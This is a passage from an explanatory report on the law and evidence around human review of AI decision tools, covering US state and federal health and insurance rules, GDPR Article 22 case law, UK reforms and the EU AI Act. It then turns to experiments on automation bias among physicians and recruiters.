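Earlier versions were stronger. One from 2025 would have required developers to submit their systems to an independent auditor and publish a summary of the results, according to a California Legislature analysis. That version also defined deployers to include any corporation using AI to support decisions about "health care resource allocation", which could well have covered the insurer in the hip case. The final definition covers only health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices.

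### The federal rule on discriminatory tools

SB 503 grew out of a federal regulation that binds health-care providers and insurers, but usually not developers. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, in 2024 under the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids organisations covered by that section to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

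The rule covers paper flowcharts and simple formulas as well as AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, told MIT News that the rule was "an important step forward" and should lead to improvements in non-AI tools that clinicians already use. One well-known target is the kidney-function formula that gave Black and white patients different results from the same blood test, which could delay Black patients' referral for a transplant.

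The rule covers hospitals, physicians and insurers through the Affordable Care Act's anti-discrimination section, which applies to health programmes that receive federal financial assistance, programmes the department itself runs, and the insurance marketplaces the act created. A hospital that takes Medicare payments is therefore covered, but a company that sells it software usually is not, because the company's income comes from its customer rather than from a federal grant or payment. California is not limited to recipients of federal money, since a state can directly regulate companies that do business there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that an early version of SB 503 used the federal term "patient care decision support tool" and applied the duty to developers as well.

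The federal duty is harder to carry out because it does not apply to developers. A hospital may not know that a tool uses race as an input unless the developer tells it. The department said in 2024 that, when judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it might consider whether the developer had supplied information about potential discrimination. That is fair to a small clinic, but a hospital could be partly excused because the developer did not supply that information, and the developer would face no consequences under this rule.

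The duties to identify and reduce risks took effect in May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's gender identity protections but left the duties on decision-support tools in place for the other characteristics. After SB 503 stalled in the Assembly that September, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still described the provider's duties as "already required by federal law".

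A separate federal rule was meant to help hospitals get the information they need. Since the department finalised it in late 2023, it has required developers of certified electronic health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied through their systems. These include the make-up of the training data, fairness tests, outside validation and a maintenance schedule. The rule has also required developers to identify and manage the risks of harm. According to The Regulatory Review, it covered software whether or not the FDA regulated it as a device, so it applied to some tools that qualify for the Cures Act exemption.

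In January 2026 the department proposed repealing these requirements, saying they had not been shown to be clinically useful. It had not made a final decision by early August. The department may be right that the disclosures do little to help physicians treat patients, since few are likely to read 31 facts about a tool between appointments. But The Regulatory Review argues that the disclosures mainly serve the hospital staff who compare, audit and choose which tools to buy. Without them, each hospital would have to negotiate for the information itself. Hospitals in California could still rely on SB 503, but only for tools with a recognised risk of bias.

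### Insurance denials reserved for clinicians

California has gone further with health insurers by reserving certain decisions for people. Under SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, health plans and insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary may not let it deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

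SB 1120 also requires the tool to use the patient's own history and clinical circumstances, and bars it from basing its determination solely on data about a group. The insurer in the hip case would have trouble meeting this standard, because its tool compared billing codes with the records of past patients. Its physician would also have to consider the rehabilitation centre's account of the patient's condition, instead of relying on a date and a short summary. If the centre had sent its nursing notes, the physician would have had a record of the infection before payment stopped.

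Among the laws that apply to the physician's side of the decision, this one comes closest to requiring meaningful review. It covers the reviewer's information and competence and gives the reviewer the decision. But it sets no minimum time, so an insurer could still assign a physician sixty files a day and claim that the physician had considered every one. Patients have sued insurers over denials that they say nobody properly reviewed, and a signature alone cannot settle whether anyone did.

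The restriction applies only to denials. An insurer may let software approve care on its own, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment. This seems a sensible use of physicians' time, as long as the insurer has them spend the hours saved on reviewing denials.

Regulators may inspect the tool, and the insurer must periodically review its performance and outcomes. These duties still apply when an insurer hires an outside company to run its reviews. The law holds the insurer responsible for the tool's compliance but does not separately require the developer to explain how the tool works, so an insurer that wants an explanation has to secure it by contract.

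Four other states passed related laws in 2025, with important differences in what they require of the reviewer:

- Maryland's HB 820 closely resembles SB 1120. It requires tools to use individual clinical information and bars them from denying, delaying or changing care.
- Nebraska's LB 77 says that an algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer might try to satisfy this with a quick human approval.
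- Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.
- Texas's SB 815 bars the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Because its definition includes systems that only recommend a decision, a strict reading would stop the hip patient's insurer from using the tool's discharge date to deny her care at all.

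State laws like these do not protect everyone with private insurance. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that large employers fund themselves, and it overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. At 78, the hip patient may well have a Medicare Advantage plan. Federal rules would then require the insurer to consider her individual circumstances and to have a physician or other professional with relevant expertise review a denial based on medical necessity. Those rules, too, bind the insurer and not the developer of its tool.

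### Who owes what

The laws differ most in what they require of developers.

| Law | Party bound | Main duty | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act exemption | Developers | Comply with device rules unless the software meets all four criteria | Enough explanation for independent review, if it wants the exemption |
| Federal health-record rule (repeal proposed January 2026) | Developers of certified health-record software | Disclose how predictive tools work and manage their risks | 31 facts about each tool |
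| 45 CFR 92.210 | Providers, insurers and others covered by the Affordable Care Act's anti-discrimination section | Identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools | Nothing, unless it is itself covered |
| AB 1979 (from January 2027) | Health facilities, clinics and practices | Take reasonable steps to preserve professionals' ability to judge independently | Nothing for decision-support tools |
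| SB 503 (from January 2027) | Developers; health facilities, clinics and practices | Identify and reduce the risk of biased impacts; deployers also monitor | Risk reduction and documentation for tools with a known or foreseeable risk of bias |
| SB 1120 | California health plans and insurers | Leave medical-necessity denials to competent clinicians and use individual patient data | Nothing directly |
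| Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas laws | Insurers and those who review claims for them | Limit or forbid automated denials; details vary | Nothing directly |

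## How do European and British rules divide duties between developer and deployer?

The European Union regulates automated decisions through two laws that divide duties differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, restricts certain decisions and places duties on the organisation that controls how personal data is used, usually the deployer. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI tools as products and places duties on both developers and deployers. The UK kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act.

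### Article 22 and the token signature

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this right as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ban does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

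Article 22's protections apply only when a decision is "solely" automated. Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applications and an employee clicks "confirm" on each rejection. The bank could argue that it owes the applicants none of these protections because a person took part. This is the incentive that Wagner described, and it is stronger in the EU than under California's privacy regulations, because in the EU a reviewer can make an otherwise illegal decision legal. Two court rulings from 2023 have made the bank's argument harder to win.

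### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

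In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that last argument. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with an insufficient score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

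The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender generally could not explain it because it would not have the information. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on the company that could do so. The ruling also meant that SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions to calculate such scores, and the Court left the German judges to determine whether German law provided one.

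In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court said that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The SCHUFA ruling applies to companies that calculate scores, but not necessarily to those that only make scoring software. SCHUFA held the data and calculated the scores itself. If a bank licensed a scoring program and ran it on its own computers, the program's developer might never handle an applicant's data, and the GDPR's duties would fall on the bank. Those duties could also fall on the bank if the developer ran the program but processed data only on the bank's instructions. If the hip patient lived in the EU, her claim against the software company would therefore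 depend partly on who controlled the data processing.

The Court also left unclear how much influence a score must have. Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but the Court did not say whether refusal in two-thirds of cases would be. Its test measures the score's influence and does not directly assess the quality of the lender's review. A bank whose staff investigate every application carefully, and nearly always agree with an accurate score, might therefore struggle to distinguish itself from one whose staff accept the score without checking it.

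### What Uber's reviewers did

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers when it ruled on claims by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software had only flagged the drivers, and that two members of its risk team had made each final decision. Under its protocols, they were to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. WageIndicator's *April 2023* places the team in Kraków, Poland.

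On paper, this process was stricter than the corroboration that California's SB 947 requires. But the court found that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. Fountain Court (2023), whose author advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court described the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

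The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court's approach is useful because the court requires evidence of what reviewers did, not just a written protocol. An interview is still an imperfect test. It lets a driver mention something the data missed, as the warehouse packer could have mentioned her scanner's battery, but it does not show that the interviewer understood the fraud software or could have recognised its mistakes.

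The fourth driver also failed to show that Uber had wrongly withheld information. The court ordered disclosure to the other three and rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified a complete refusal. So a driver who gets a real but poor review can end up with weaker rights to learn about the software than one who gets none. Disclosure to the other three was slow, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

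### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which Parliament had enacted in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do these things:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.
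- Article 22B keeps a ban, with narrow exceptions, on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.
- Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

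The new definition makes explicit that a token reviewer does not count, which the Dutch judges had to work out for themselves. The reform also makes token reviewers less useful, because employers that only want to automate their decisions now have a legal way to do so. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers can either admit that a process is automated and apply the safeguards, or make the human involvement meaningful. Employers still have some reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role, because doing so would spare them the safeguards.

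The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* says the draft reinforces the regulator's long-standing view that human involvement requires a person to review the decision before it takes effect and to have real discretion to change it. The draft excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type.

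Organisations seem to need the help. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Officials who act on a tool's advice

The UK safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose a council uses a tool to rank families waiting for emergency housing, and a housing officer reads each file, considers the ranking and decides. The officer's involvement is meaningful, so a family that the tool ranked too low cannot rely on Article 22C, even if the ranking heavily influenced the decision.

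Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of public law should fill this gap. The rule requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. It comes from a 1970s dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Lord Diplock set out the test in the House of Lords and concluded that the secretary had not informed himself adequately.

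Huq argues that officials who rely on an AI tool should check the facts of the case and also make reasonable inquiries into whether the tool is suitable and reliable, and that the more they rely on it, the more they should ask. The council, for example, would need to know whether anyone had tested the housing tool on families like those in its area.

In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that authorities mainly decide for themselves what to investigate, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely when important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because whether it was rational to rely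 on a tool may depend largely on how reliable the tool is.

Huq's version is easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new standard. But a council might well satisfy it by reading the developer's test results and running a short trial, even if a better inquiry would have exposed a serious fault.

The Tameside duty could still put pressure on developers through their public-sector customers. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs. A careful council would therefore ask for this information before buying a tool. The duty does not apply to private employers making ordinary staffing decisions, so it would not help the packer.

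British law otherwise leaves much of the division of duties to contracts. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that this gives powerful developers "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are in a worse position to identify risks.

### What the AI Act requires of each party

The AI Act applies to developers directly. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. If the packer worked in Rotterdam, the tool that scored her would be high-risk even if a manager made the final decision. Developers can claim an exemption for some tools that pose no significant risk, but not for tools that profile people.

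Article 14 covers the design of the tool. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the tool, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing the tool must be able to:

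- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

For the packer's manager, this could mean a warning that the tool treats missing scans as unpacked parcels, and a display that flags scanners with unusual gaps. It would also mean a way to reject the packer's score. Neither SB 947 nor the FDA's exemption requires developers to provide any of this.

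The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk tool at work. In Rotterdam, the packer would therefore know about the tool before it scored her, whereas under SB 947 she would learn of it only when she was dismissed, if at all.

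Together, the two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs:

| Condition of meaningful review | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Make the tool's limits and outputs understandable | Follow the instructions; check the input data it controls |
| Competence | Help users stay aware of automation bias | Choose and train suitable people |
| Time | No express duty | No express duty, though "support" might include it |
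| Authority | Provide a way to override and stop the tool | Give the overseer authority to use it |

The AI Act does not specifically require deployers to give reviewers enough time, and Article 26 expressly preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources. A warehouse could train its managers well and still give them two minutes to review each dismissal. A manager could argue that this was not "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum review time.

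Article 14 also does not generally require a person to check each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. For other tools, the overseer might watch a dashboard and intervene occasionally. The GDPR is then the main law that stops the deployer from leaving individual decisions entirely to the tool.

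Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, criticise both laws for not distinguishing between ways of involving people. They illustrate three of these with a route planner. A driver might only be able to accept or reject a single route, might choose among several, or might answer questions and change the plan as it develops. They call the first "trivial monitoring" because the driver can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect the result.

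A manager who can only accept or reject the packer's score is in the same position. A more useful tool would let him exclude the days when her scanner was failing and then recalculate the score. Article 14 could be read to encourage that, but an override button is easier to build and to show to a regulator. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that closer collaboration has a drawback, since the more often work passes between a person and a tool, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for the outcome.

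### Later dates and older tools

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for tools like the packer's on 2 August 2026. A week before that deadline, the EU postponed them by publishing *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, including employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

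It also weakened a more general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Developers and deployers must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

Tools already on the market may be exempt for much longer. If a tool reached the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model, so a developer could sell its first packer-scoring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged product to new warehouses for years. Those warehouses would not owe Article 26's duties for that tool, because the exemption covers deployers too. Developers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if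 the design has not changed.

Because software rarely stays unchanged for long, the exemption may do less harm. But it gives developers a reason to call their updates minor and to avoid redesigns that would make a tool easier to oversee.

### Who checks that oversight works?

For most of the listed uses, including employment and credit, developers assess their own compliance before selling a tool. Of those uses, only biometric systems are on the European Union's new list of categories for outside assessors. High-risk medical devices, however, already need an outside assessment under product law. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can investigate any high-risk system once it is on sale, and breaches can lead to fines.

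McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to provide a properly empowered overseer or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint about enforcement is overstated, given these regulators and fines. The complaint about providing an overseer is fair while the standards remain unfinished, and finished standards may not solve the problem. A developer can show that its override button works and that users understand its explanations without measuring whether busy managers catch wrong scores. The deployer must monitor the tool, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to test its reviewers, for example by slipping in files with known errors.

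This allows each side to blame the other. If the Rotterdam manager misses the battery fault, the developer can say that the warehouse trained him badly, and the warehouse can say that it followed the developer's instructions. A regulator with access to both companies could investigate those claims. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. The packer has no such access and would have to persuade the regulator or one of these bodies to look into the case.

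Article 86 of the AI Act does give her a right to an explanation. Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk tool's output can ask the deployer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human reviewer was meaningfully involved, unlike the rights that come with Article 22 of the GDPR. But the deployer here is the warehouse, which may not know the answer.

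In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot points out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its records may show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model ran, what thresholds applied, or how later processing changed the result. If the developer updated the tool between the packer's dismissal and her complaint, rerunning her data might produce a different score.

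The Act only partly solves this problem. Developers must design high-risk tools to record events automatically, and must supply instructions that explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. But Article 26 requires the warehouse to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", normally for at least six months. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the most useful records, and Article 26 does not entitle the warehouse to demand them. The warehouse should therefore secure access in its contract before using the tool. The Act does not create a right to damages, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, so the packer would have to seek compensation under other laws, such as national employment law.

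## Do reviewers catch a tool's errors in experiments, and what helps them?

Most of the laws described so far depend on a reviewer who overrules the tool when it is wrong and follows it when it is right. Missed errors get more attention, but a reviewer who overrules a good tool too often also harms people.

### When review reduces errors

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop paying for a patient's care. Suppose the tool errs at rate e, the reviewer catches a share d of its errors, and the reviewer wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. Two kinds of error remain after review: the ones the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), and the correct answers the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

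e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the hip patient's insurer runs 1,000 files through a tool that errs 5 percent of the time, so 50 recommendations are wrong and 950 are right. The physician catches 20 of the errors, or 40 percent, which leaves 30. If the physician also overrules 3 percent of the correct recommendations, that adds 28.5 new errors, and the error rate rises from 5 percent to 5.85 percent. If the physician catches the same 20 errors but overrules only 1 percent of the correct recommendations, that adds 9.5 new errors, and the rate falls from 5 percent to 3.95 percent.

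Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer is more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, where e is the tool's error rate. This threshold rises quickly as tools improve. In the following table, the reviewer always catches 40 percent of the tool's errors.

| Tool's error rate | After review, if f is 3% | After review, if f is 1% | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overrule a wrong answer |
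|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 4 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 9 |
| 5% | 5.85% | 3.95% | 19 |
| 2% | 4.14% | 2.18% | 49 |
| 1% | 3.57% | 1.59% | 99 |

Even a reviewer who makes many mistakes can improve on a poor tool. But if the tool errs 1 percent of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes one in a hundred correct answers does more harm than good unless they catch nearly every error, because correct answers far outnumber errors. As a tool improves, the share of errors reviewers catch (d) and the share of correct answers they wrongly change (f) would probably change too. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, and the errors that survive several rounds of improvement may be the hardest to spot.

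The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some are often more harmful than others. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations were denials, and a wrongful denial is five times as harmful as a wrongful payment. The physician who raised the error rate to 5.85 percent would still have reduced total harm by more than a quarter. A legislator could reasonably want that review, but would need to know d and f to tell whether it was worth having.

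### Physicians and a failing heart monitor

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested how physicians respond when a good tool starts to fail. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set its answers by hand, so that it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound also didn't match the picture on the screen, as a further clue to the malfunction.

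Two standards have been proposed for judging oversight. One requires the person and the tool together to do better than the tool alone, while the other requires them only to do at least as well as the person alone.

In the first ten recordings, the physicians fell short of the higher standard, as they were right 81 percent of the time and the AI was right 90 percent. The formula implies that they wrongly overruled 10 to 21 percent of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

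As the AI got worse, the physicians outperformed it but fell below the lower standard. Half of them recorded a judgement before seeing each recommendation, and these unaided judgements were more accurate than the final answers physicians gave with the AI's help. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians were right 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

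After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial judgements during the experiment, even though those judgements stayed just as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

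The AI's performance in the experiment deteriorated much faster than most real tools' would, which should have made the problem easier to notice. But the physicians had no patient in front of them and no other test results to check against, which could have made it harder. The physicians' level of experience made no difference to the results.

### How far a wrong answer pulls people

A mammography experiment had starker results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings as they rated mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists,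 and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

Experience therefore helped a lot, unlike in the heart-sound experiment, but even the best readers were wrong more than half the time. According to the review, the AI was simulated and the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A tool whose suggestions are wrong 30 percent of the time is also much worse than one a hospital would knowingly buy.

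The effect extends beyond images. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5 percent of the time when an AI tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40 percent when it suggested the wrong one.

### When the pair beats both

A crossover experiment run from Peking University Third Hospital had a better result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with an AI's help and once without, two weeks apart. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and their reading time fell from about 14 seconds per scan to about 9.

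The experimenters sorted all 8,000 assisted readings by whether the AI was right, whether the clinician had been right alone, and whether the clinician was right with help. This breakdown gives real values for the formula. The AI was wrong in about 9 percent of readings. The clinicians caught roughly 67 percent of those errors and overruled the AI's correct answers less than 1 percent of the time. Together they were therefore wrong in 3.6 percent of readings, compared with 9 percent for the AI alone and nearly 13 percent for the clinicians alone.

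The clinicians in this study also showed automation bias. Without help, they had been right in about 77 percent of the cases that the AI got wrong, and seeing its answer lowered their accuracy on those cases by about ten percentage points. In 132 readings, a wrong AI answer turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one, which accounted for almost half of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI. But the AI also led them to correct a wrong diagnosis 833 times. General orthopaedic clinicians improved the most, from 79 to 95.5 percent accuracy, and were also the most easily misled. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

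The knee clinicians seem to have done so much better than the physicians listening to heart sounds partly because they had information the AI lacked, though the trials differ in too many respects to be certain. They saw each patient's history and physical examination as well as the scan, while the AI used only the scan. They and the AI tended to make mistakes on different patients, and a pair can outperform both its members only when that happens. The heart-sound physicians had little besides the recording that the AI analyzed. This fits the hip case, where the physician needs the nursing notes more than a second look at the billing codes.

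The knee result calls for caution because the clinicians were looking for a single injury, which focuses attention more than normal clinic work does, and because two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

Schlicker and colleagues found that people can reduce the accuracy of a highly reliable system, and that an unreliable system can make people less accurate than they are unaided. They cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of many earlier experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, for both failures. The knee trial shows that neither failure is inevitable.

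### Bias that no single file reveals

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants screened résumés for 16 occupations. Each time, they saw five candidates and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers had checked that these four were similarly qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so a sensible choice always meant two men from one racial group and one from the other.

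Without AI recommendations, participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, they did so 90 percent of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, the figure fell to 9 percent. Participants also closely followed milder biases, which came from tests of real language models. When the AI favoured white candidates for these jobs about 74 percent of the time, participants did so 75 percent of the time.

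Even participants who called the AI's recommendations low quality were swayed by them. Their preference for white candidates in high-status jobs dropped by about 45 points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

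These results are worrying, but they measure something different from the medical trials. The four candidates were equally good, so no individual choice to follow the AI was wrong. The harm appeared only across hundreds of choices, and each participant saw just three sets of recommendations. A conscientious recruiter with a single file could not have detected it either. The participants were online workers paid a flat $8.65, and in 15 percent of trials they chose the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were not reading closely. The researchers excluded those trials.

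Wilson and her co-authors conclude in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that human-in-the-loop policies do not deal with this problem. That seems right for a rule that only requires someone to look at each application. A second person who compares outcomes across groups, as Baum and Laux recommend, would have a much better chance of catching it. Schlicker and colleagues make a similar suggestion for malfunctions, since hospitals and developers can monitor a tool across thousands of patients, which a single physician cannot do.

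Recruiters do not always reproduce a tool's bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared candidate lists from recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a mixture of the two on a recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer to women and men than those of the AI alone, and fairness increased with the amount of human deliberation. The three methods may have differed in other ways that affected fairness, but the result is a useful check on the résumé experiment because it comes from actual recruiting.

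### Physicians using language models

A language model can be harder to review than a tool that gives a rating, because its output includes a fluent argument for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this confident language increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

In the best-known early trial, by contrast, physicians gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, researchers in 2024 gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

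That model was GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says that a later GPT-4 trial, which gave physicians information in stages, found a modest improvement. It adds that other recent work points to larger benefits when physicians receive training or work through a case with the model. In the paper's own randomised simulation, an AI made spoken suggestions during the consultation, and the researchers too saw a sign of overreliance.

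In another trial, according to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their mistakes. They then diagnosed six cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Half the physicians received error-free suggestions, and the others received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All of them were free to reject the suggestions. The newsletter reports that physicians anchored on confident advice despite their training.

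Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted with consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot.

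They may well be right, since a physician with a patient in the room has plenty of independent information. But the notes would also have been unchanged if the physicians had ignored the chatbot. The trial also cannot show how many errors the physicians would have caught, because nobody planted any in the chatbot's output.

### What improves error detection?

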